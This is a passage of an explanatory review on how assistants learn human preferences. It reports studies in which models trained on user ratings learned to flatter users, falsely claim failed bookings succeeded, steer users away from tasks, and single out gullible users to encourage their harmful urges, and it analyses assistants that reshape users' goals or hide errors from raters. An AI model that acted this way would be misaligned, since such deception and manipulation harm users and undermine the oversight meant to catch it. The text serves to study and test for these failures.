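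A person can't tell whether an assistant is hiding things for their benefit or to conceal damage, such as a chipped plate. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. The packing assistant could say "I left out the three boxes that looked too weak", which would take a few seconds and remove most of the reason to hide the boxes.

### Approval that flattery can buy

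On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said such ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable answers. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

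OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the sycophantic model. It did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. Asking users whether they like a model can't reveal sycophancy, because sycophancy is part of why they like it.

Flattery also corrupts what an assistant learns about a person's goals. Suppose a care-first person expects a wrapped plate and the packing assistant leaves it bare. At a beta of 2, they approve with probability 0.23. If the assistant adds a compliment that pleases them as much as 1.2 points of good packing, they approve with probability 0.77, as often as a speed-first person would without the compliment. If the assistant ignores the compliment's effect, it takes the approval as evidence that the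 person puts speed first, lowers its probability that they put care first from 0.30 to 0.11, and leaves more plates bare.

### Picking out the people who can be swayed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on user ratings can change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users talked to it and gave especially good conversations a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down. Training then made answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, and the process was repeated with the new model.

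In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, people told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as the urge to use drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging those urges. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training, despite safety training that discouraged it.

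Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging their harmful urges, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that such users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without this hint.

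Training can favor encouraging a harmful urge even when only a tiny minority of users reward it. Suppose that encouragement gains one point with 2% of users and loses one point with the other 98%. Encouraging everybody loses an average of 0.96 points per user, so an assistant that can't tell users apart scores higher by never doing it. An assistant that can tell them apart gains an average of 0.02 points per user by encouraging only the 2%. A smaller group yields a smaller gain but never a loss, so training always pushes the assistant at least weakly toward targeting that group.

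Paid raters are a little safer from manipulation, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses. A personal assistant, however, has to observe how a particular person reacts to learn what they want, and those reactions also show what they are susceptible to.

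Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful even when these made up as much as 75% of the data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and more often steered users away from making them, which the second model was worse at detecting.

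The trained models didn't seem to recognise the harm either. When Williams and colleagues let one write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it would reassure a supervisor who relied on it.

The experiments show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it would do so in practice. Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers. They concede that one setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the chatbot more highly, was unrealistic. The same behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers also cite a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues,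 in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct.

### When the person's goals can change

Flattery and hidden errors make a person misjudge how well the work meets their standards, but an assistant can also change the standards themselves. Suppose that in an hour it can either wrap ten plates or pack twenty bare. A person who puts care first values the wrapped plates at 8 and the bare ones at 4. If the assistant first persuades them that speed matters more, they value the twenty bare plates at 16. The persuasion raises the assistant's score from 8 to 16, even though the work is worth only 4 by the person's original standards.

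Most of the methods in this field treat the reward parameters $\theta$ as fixed, so they can't represent this choice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the assistant's action $a$ change both the state of the world and the person:

$$P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

The total reward then depends on which version of the person does the judging. If $\theta_t$ describes the person at step $t$ of $H$ steps, three natural totals are

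$$\sum_t R(s_t, a_t; \theta_0), \qquad \sum_t R(s_t, a_t; \theta_t), \qquad \sum_t R(s_t, a_t; \theta_H)$$

for the person at the start, at each moment, and at the end.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective.

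Judging by Bob's original values avoids the problem if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he is already a believer and begins to have doubts, the system will try to restore his belief, because he originally wanted more conspiracy theories. The packing assistant would have a milder version of this fault, since it would go on wrapping the plates even if the person found out that they cost very little to replace and sensibly stopped caring about them.

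Serving a person's original values can also give an assistant a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps doing so no matter how long he is miserable.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

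| Whose judgement counts | Reason for choosing it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | they are the one living through it | making the person easier to please pays off |
| The person at the end | people often judge better in hindsight | the assistant can change them however it likes, since their earlier objections don't count |
| The person at the start | later changes don't affect the score | it holds people to old values and can still change them, as with the poet |
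| The person as they would have become without the assistant | it leaves room for natural growth | the assistant gets no credit for helping them grow further, and can still push them away from that path |
| The person at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't alter how they develop | it rules out influence | the assistant may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at the next moment only | the assistant has no reason to plan a long campaign | clickbait works at once, and the assistant can't plan useful work either |
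| One version that the designer selects | it works if the designer is right | somebody has to decide which version is right, and serving it may still change the person |
| Every possible version, each of which must be at least as well off as with no assistant | no version loses from having the assistant | often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last answer themselves, and they consider excessive caution its main weakness. In Bob's case, the sceptic and the believer disagree about everything the system could do, so it may do nothing. But the rule can also be too permissive. If nobody would pack any plates without the assistant, both versions of the packing person gain from having twenty packed unwrapped. The care-first version gains 4 instead of the 8 that wrapping would have brought, but the rule still allows the persuasion because both versions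 gain. The rule guarantees only that the person is no worse off than without the assistant, which is a low standard for a good assistant.

Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem either. An assistant that considers only the next step can't carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, and it has no reason to accept a loss now to make the person easier to please later. But it also ignores later harms. Clickbait raises a reader's interest today but lowers their trust in the site next month, and only a system that plans at least that far ahead will avoid it for that reason. Carroll and colleagues study a simple model in which a person can change irreversibly from one version of themselves to another. They prove that a system that maximizes the sum of momentary reactions will always bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person is easier to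 satisfy in the long run.

The mathematics can't determine which changes are legitimate. Bob's numbers could equally describe somebody who hates the gym on the first visit and loves it afterwards, and most people in that position would be glad a friend had dragged them there. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows every version of the person perfectly, so better inference wouldn't solve the problem. They take some comfort in the fact that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, but friends, unlike an assistant that learns from feedback, are rarely scored on how satisfied they leave us.

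### Shaping the person on purpose

In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue that an assistant should model its effects on people and use them well, because its actions affect people whether or not its designers plan for this. They add the person's internal state, including trust, expectations and comfort, to the planning problem. The assistant can't observe this state directly, so it has to estimate it from signals such as facial expression and posture. It receives one reward for progress on the task and another for the person's satisfaction, and has to balance the two.

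Such an assistant might notice that someone has begun to distrust it, and it might slow down until they are comfortable again. This would suit the packing assistant. After chipping a plate, it could handle the next few glasses slowly and in full view. The person would lose a minute but could see whether it had become more careful.

Tsoi and colleagues also suggest that in some situations the assistant might aim to exceed low expectations, because people enjoy a pleasant surprise. That goal is harder to defend, because the assistant can also influence the expectations. If it knows that it will finish packing at ten but says midnight, the person is delighted when it finishes early. A reward for satisfaction doesn't distinguish this misleading estimate from faster work.

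Tsoi and colleagues warn that an agent that can influence people for good can use the same means to influence them for ill, a problem they call influential inseparability. They argue that designers can limit an influence only if the system represents it explicitly, and they suggest restricting how fast the assistant may change a person's trust, or penalising it for reducing the person's autonomy. Carroll and colleagues also argue that ignoring the influence doesn't remove it. But Tsoi and colleagues go further by rewarding the assistant for its effect on the person, and they leave the safeguards to future work.

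In one experiment, students were told to steer a robot dog around obstacles either competently or incompetently, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that people notice how well a robot moves, but it is only slight evidence that a robot can manage their trust in a way that serves them.

### Later outcomes, hidden checks and limits on influence

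Judging an assistant by what happens later works well against hidden failures. The traveller finds out at the airport that there is no booking, and the programmer finds out the next day that CUDA isn't installed. If the rating comes after the discovery, hiding errors earns its true value of 3, which is less than the 3.5 for honest logging. The delay can be a problem, though, because someone may not open the box of glasses for a month and may then blame the movers.

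Asking people to judge advice later also gives some protection against flattery, because they may regret advice that pleased them at the time. The delay doesn't help when the assistant has changed what they want. The person who now prefers speed will be just as happy with the twenty bare plates next week, and will still give the assistant 16 points.

With hidden checks, the rater sees some of the work in full, and the assistant doesn't know in advance which part. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive, complete evaluations with many cheap, partial ones. In the CUDA example, suppose a checker sees everything in a share $c$ of cases and scores those at their true value. Hiding errors then earns $4.5 - 1.5c$ on average, which is less than the 3.5 earned by honest behavior only when the checker examines more than two thirds of the cases.

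That would be impractical for most purposes, but a penalty reduces the amount of checking needed. If the assistant loses another 20 points for every hidden failure the checker finds, hiding earns $4.5 - 11.5c$, and checking 9% of cases is enough. The assistant must not be able to tell which cases will be checked, or it will be honest only in those. For flattery, the checker must be someone the assistant hasn't charmed, and must look for subtle steering as well as open lies, as the booking experiment showed. If the checker finds twenty bare plates but the person is content with them, the checker has nothing to report.

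Protecting what the person wants therefore requires some direct limit on influence, but a limit can be too loose or too strict. Tsoi and colleagues suggest restricting how fast trust may change, but small changes can still add up. On a scale from 0 to 1, an assistant allowed to raise trust by 0.01 a day can take it from 0.5 to 0.9 in 40 days. A ban on all influence, however, would stop the assistant from mentioning that the plates are cheap to replace, which the person might well want to know.

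A more promising limit removes the reward for influence but leaves the assistant free to inform. If the person changes their mind and the assistant can score no more than the 8 points it would have earned otherwise, it gains nothing by persuading them, and it can still tell them what the plates cost. The designer would have to estimate what the person would have wanted if the assistant had said nothing, which is feasible for an evening of packing but much harder for an assistant that somebody has consulted every day for years.

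## Testing whether the assistant has learned the right goals

A person may approve of an assistant because it flatters them, hides the harm it has done or has persuaded them to agree with it, so their approval doesn't prove that it has learned what they want. A proper test compares the assistant's estimate of the person's goals with their actual goals, and the result depends heavily on what the tester measures.

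Suppose the person's true weights are 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for care. An assistant that has learned weights of 1.6 and 0.4 doubles the score of every option, so it always picks what the person would pick. A second assistant, which has learned 0.55 and 0.45, agrees with the person in preferring a bare plate to one wrapped in paper. Then padded sleeves become available. They protect a plate as well as paper does but take less time, so a plate in a sleeve scores 0.4 on speed and 1 on care. The person still prefers a bare plate, by 0.80 to 0.52, but the second assistant prefers the sleeve, by 0.67 to 0.55. Each plate it puts in a sleeve scores 0.28 lower on the person's true weights than a bare plate would.

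| Measure | Learned weights (1.6, 0.4) | Learned weights (0.55, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the person's weights | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Same ranking of speed and care? | yes | yes |
| Same choice between bare and paper? | yes | yes |
| Same choice once there are sleeves? | yes | no |
| Reward lost per plate once there are sleeves | 0 | 0.28 |

The harmless estimate looks worse when measured by distance. Measuring the angle between the weights instead fixes this case, because doubling the weights doesn't change the angle. But Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, prove that the reward lost has no upper limit unless the angle is exactly zero. They also drew random weights for simulated users in three robot tasks and treated other random weights as the robot's estimates. The correlation between closeness in angle and the reward earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45.

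Reward lost is what the person cares about, but a measurement of it applies only to the situation in which it was taken. In one of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's examples, a robot steers to a goal using two different estimates of the user's weights. The first scored 0.98 out of 1 and the second 0.92. When they moved the goal, the second produced the ideal path and the first fell to 0.95. Across random tasks, the correlation between reward in one situation and reward in another was 0.44 for navigation and 0.48 for driving, but 0.80 for serving drinks. These figures show how badly the measures can mislead, but not how often they do, because none of the estimates came from actual learning.

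Reward weights matter only because they affect a robot's choices. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) therefore proposes that a robot ask questions that help it learn how to behave, such as how to rank options, rather than the exact value of every weight.

### Comparing reward functions directly

The usual way to check a learned reward function is to train an assistant on it and watch what the assistant does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example of how this fails. A person prefers A to B and B to C, but the assistant has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the assistant always chooses it and looks perfect. When A is no longer available, it chooses C, the person's least favourite.

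Their alternative, called EPIC, compares the two reward functions without training anything. It first removes the kind of bonus that cancels out over time and so can't affect the best behaviour. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of rewards over a chosen range of situations, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Choosing a single plate involves no such bonuses, so only the correlation remains. If the comparison covers only bare plates and paper, the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.45) have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Adding sleeves, and counting all three options equally, lowers the correlation to 0.49 and raises the distance to 0.51. The method can find the disagreement only if the tester includes sleeves.

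Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the reward the person can lose, even in an environment that works differently:

$$\text{reward lost} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the rewards and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $K$ is large if situations that are common in use were rare in the comparison. The limit is loose. If $K$ and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ are both 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the person loses at most 1.6.

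The guarantee also covers only assistants that pursue their learned goal perfectly. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances whose guarantee extends to partly trained assistants. It also proves that a large distance means pursuing the wrong reward function can do real damage. To use these distances, the tester has to know how actions change the world, which EPIC doesn't require.

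Both methods need the person's true reward function, which nobody has outside simulations. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank several ways of behaving and score a reward function by how well it reproduces the ranking. An ordinary person could rank four packed boxes, for example. In a study, 11 practitioners picked a reward function that trained a good agent 41% more often when they had access to the score.

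In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) also proposed four measures that don't need the true reward function and tested them with people. A factor analysis, which looks for scores that rise and fall together, found two separate components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's and the agent's features and weights are, and policy alignment is how similarly they behave for a given reward function. The pizza study fits this split, since combining both kinds of feedback gave the lowest weight error but not the fewest actions against people's preferences. A tester who measures only one component can miss a failure in the other. For example, the assistant that would reach for the sleeves agrees with the person about every plate until the sleeves appear, and an assistant with perfect weights can still plan badly.

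### A driving test for goals

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short test that a person could give to any robot to check whether it is aligned, without testing it in every situation. They call a robot aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, from every starting situation, its behaviour earns at most $\epsilon$ less reward, by the person's standards, than the best possible behaviour.

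To build the test, they list every situation together with its best action $a$ and each worse action $b$. If $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_b$ are the total features that follow from each, a robot with weights $w'$ agrees with the person when

$$w' \cdot (\Phi_a - \Phi_b) > 0$$

Many of these conditions follow from others, and the method removes those that do. For the person who puts speed first, preferring bare plates to paper requires $w'_{\text{speed}} > w'_{\text{care}}$, and preferring them to sleeves requires $0.6\,w'_{\text{speed}} > w'_{\text{care}}$. If no weight is negative, any assistant that meets the condition about sleeves also meets the one about paper. A single question about sleeves is therefore enough, and an assistant with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 fails it.

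On a small grid where a robot must reach a goal without falling into water, two questions were enough to test any robot that met the assumptions. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, Brown and colleagues reduced 100 recorded preferences to a six-question test that classified every candidate reward function correctly. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

The guarantee of exact agreement requires that the robot always take an action that is best by its own reward function, and that this function be a weighted sum of features it shares with the person. The tester must also be able to ask about the robot's rewards or preferences. Watching its actions isn't enough, because a robot that chooses at random will sometimes choose correctly but may choose wrongly the next time.

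Shared features are the harder assumption to meet in a kitchen. If neither the assistant nor the test accounts for reach, the assistant can pass and still put the breakfast plates where they are hard to get to. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can now detect when a feature is missing and ask for it. That helps when the detection works, but the experiments with cups and laptops showed that a robot can be confident even when it is wrong.

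### Why a smooth session proves little

An evening without corrections may mean only that nothing tested the assistant's goals. If the choice is always between leaving plates bare and wrapping them in paper, an assistant with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 could pack for years without making a mistake.

The person may also have stopped checking. Suppose the assistant starts with a belief of 0.70 that the person puts speed first, packs ten plates bare, and hears nothing. If it assumes that the person considers each plate at a beta of 2, its belief rises almost to 1. If it allows a 10% chance that the person got tired or gave up before the first plate, its belief rises only to 0.79, because a person who has given up would leave all ten plates bare whatever their goals.

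Following an assistant's recommendations is also weak evidence that it has learned the person's goals. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes a simulated search of 40 buildings for gunmen. At each building, an agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, which took time but prevented injury. When the agent didn't adapt to them, people's trust in it averaged about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 by the end, but they still followed about 28 of its 40 recommendations. They presumably agreed with many of these for their own reasons.

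### When adapting raises trust

The same project tested whether people trust an agent more when it adopts their values. Each participant worked with three agents. One assumed the person shared its weights on health and time. Another learned the person's weights but used them only to predict the person's actions. The third, the adaptive agent, learned the weights and also based its recommendations on them.

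| | Average trust, no learning | Average trust, adaptive | Recommendations followed, no learning | Recommendations followed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting guess (30 people) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| No useful starting guess (24 people) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 28.2 | 35.6 |

When data from earlier participants provided a good starting guess, adapting made no significant difference to trust, and people were less willing to rely on the adaptive agent than on one that didn't learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive agent's small changes made it harder to predict. Without such a guess, adapting raised trust substantially and people thought they had performed better, but their actual performance did not differ significantly.

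The size of that gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. In a 12-person pilot reported in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) had used the uninformed guess to set the weights of the agents that didn't adapt, although people in this task tend to care more about health than time. If the larger study did the same, it compared the adaptive agent with one whose values suited few participants.

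Trust can also be high when the values are wrong. In simulations by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a mismatch between the person's and the robot's weights lowered trust only when threats were common. When threats were rare, people trusted even a badly matched robot. When both partners were extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their values matched, because the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and at most buildings using the armoured robot turned out to be a waste of time. Similarly, a packing assistant that leaves everything unwrapped will keep the person's trust as long as the van never hits a pothole.

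Real people may judge more patiently than this model. But the scout study supports the same conclusion, since trust did not differ significantly between groups whose scouts had learned the person's priorities to very different degrees. Trust is worth measuring because people ignore assistants they distrust, but it can't replace a test of what the assistant has learned.

### Remembering a preference and acting on it

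Language-model assistants usually have no explicit reward function to compare with the user's goals, so researchers test what they say and what they do, which can differ. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that polishes an email mentioning the user's peanut allergy, stores the fact, and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

In one study, researchers planted 1,000 preferences in simulated conversations and tested each in two ways. They asked the assistant about the preference directly, and they gave it a task where the preference mattered but wasn't mentioned. For the task, a judge model decided whether the assistant's answer took the preference into account better than the answer it gave without the conversation history. Even the best of the 16 systems acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it recalled, and the rate was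 lowest for preferences about health and therapy. The comparison is strict, because a model whose default answer is already careful has little room to improve. Still, the gap between recalling preferences and acting on them undermines any test that relies on asking the assistant about them.

Adding a memory system called Mem0 to GPT-4o-mini, an older model, raised the share from 16.3% to 54.6%. How users revealed a preference also mattered. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99.3% of the preferences users stated outright, but only 49.0% of those that came up in passing.

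An assistant can also act on a preference the person no longer has. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 360 simulated users over six months. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but mentions only the new job. Each of the 4,245 questions has five possible answers, and if the preference has changed, one of the wrong answers fits the old preference. The best of 25 models got 52.8% right, and all 25 chose the outdated answer more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

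Two of the newest models did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations, so forgetting wasn't the main problem. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. The low scores should be read with caution, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. That probably helps explain why ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The conversations also leave room for doubt about the right answer, since many chief executives enjoy a Socratic argument.

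Other recent benchmarks cover other failures. Part of *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) checks whether a model can apply an unstated preference to a tool setting that has not come up before. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests whether models can tell when to apply a preference and when to ignore it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) recommends free-form answers as the main test because they are closest to how people use these models.

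According to *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), existing benchmarks still can't distinguish an assistant that fails to retrieve a preference from one that fails to notice the preference has become unreliable. Most of the users in these tests are synthetic. *UserToolBench* (2026), which hides the user's profile and tests which tools a model chooses, warns that synthetic dialogue may lack the hesitation and changes of topic found in real conversations, so a good score is only a partial estimate of how well a model performs in real use.

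### A practical test

A developer, or a patient user, could combine these lessons as follows.

1. Collect the person's own choices in about twenty situations before they see the assistant's, since people tend to agree with whatever is in front of them. Repeat a few of the questions later. Somebody who answers at a beta of 2 will choose the same option both times only 64% of the time, and even an assistant that always knew the better option would match 77% of their answers.
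2. Pick situations in which plausible goals lead to different choices, and keep them out of training. For the packing assistant, these could include the sleeves, the breakfast plates and an evening when the paper runs out. Add one where the preference shouldn't apply, such as a box of dishes that belongs to a neighbour.
3. Ask the assistant what it thinks the person wants. Then, in a separate session, give it the task without a reminder.
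4. Have the person say how much they would mind each wrong choice, and report the worst one as well as the average. An assistant that wastes paper on nine plates has done less harm than one that breaks an heirloom.
5. Inspect finished work at random, including work the person wouldn't normally see. Twenty plates without a mistake still leave room for an error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.
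6. Check that the person is still paying attention. With their agreement, the assistant can occasionally pack a cheap plate wrongly on purpose. If nobody objects, silence about the other plates means little.
7. Repeat the test after a break, with new situations, and again after a large change such as a new job or a baby. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. After 17.5% of the planned events that went ahead, several related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, though some of that may be noise in the ratings. Collect the person's choices afresh each time. If their answers have changed and the assistant's haven't, it is working from an old picture of them. If only the assistant's have changed, it has probably lost or overwritten something it once knew.
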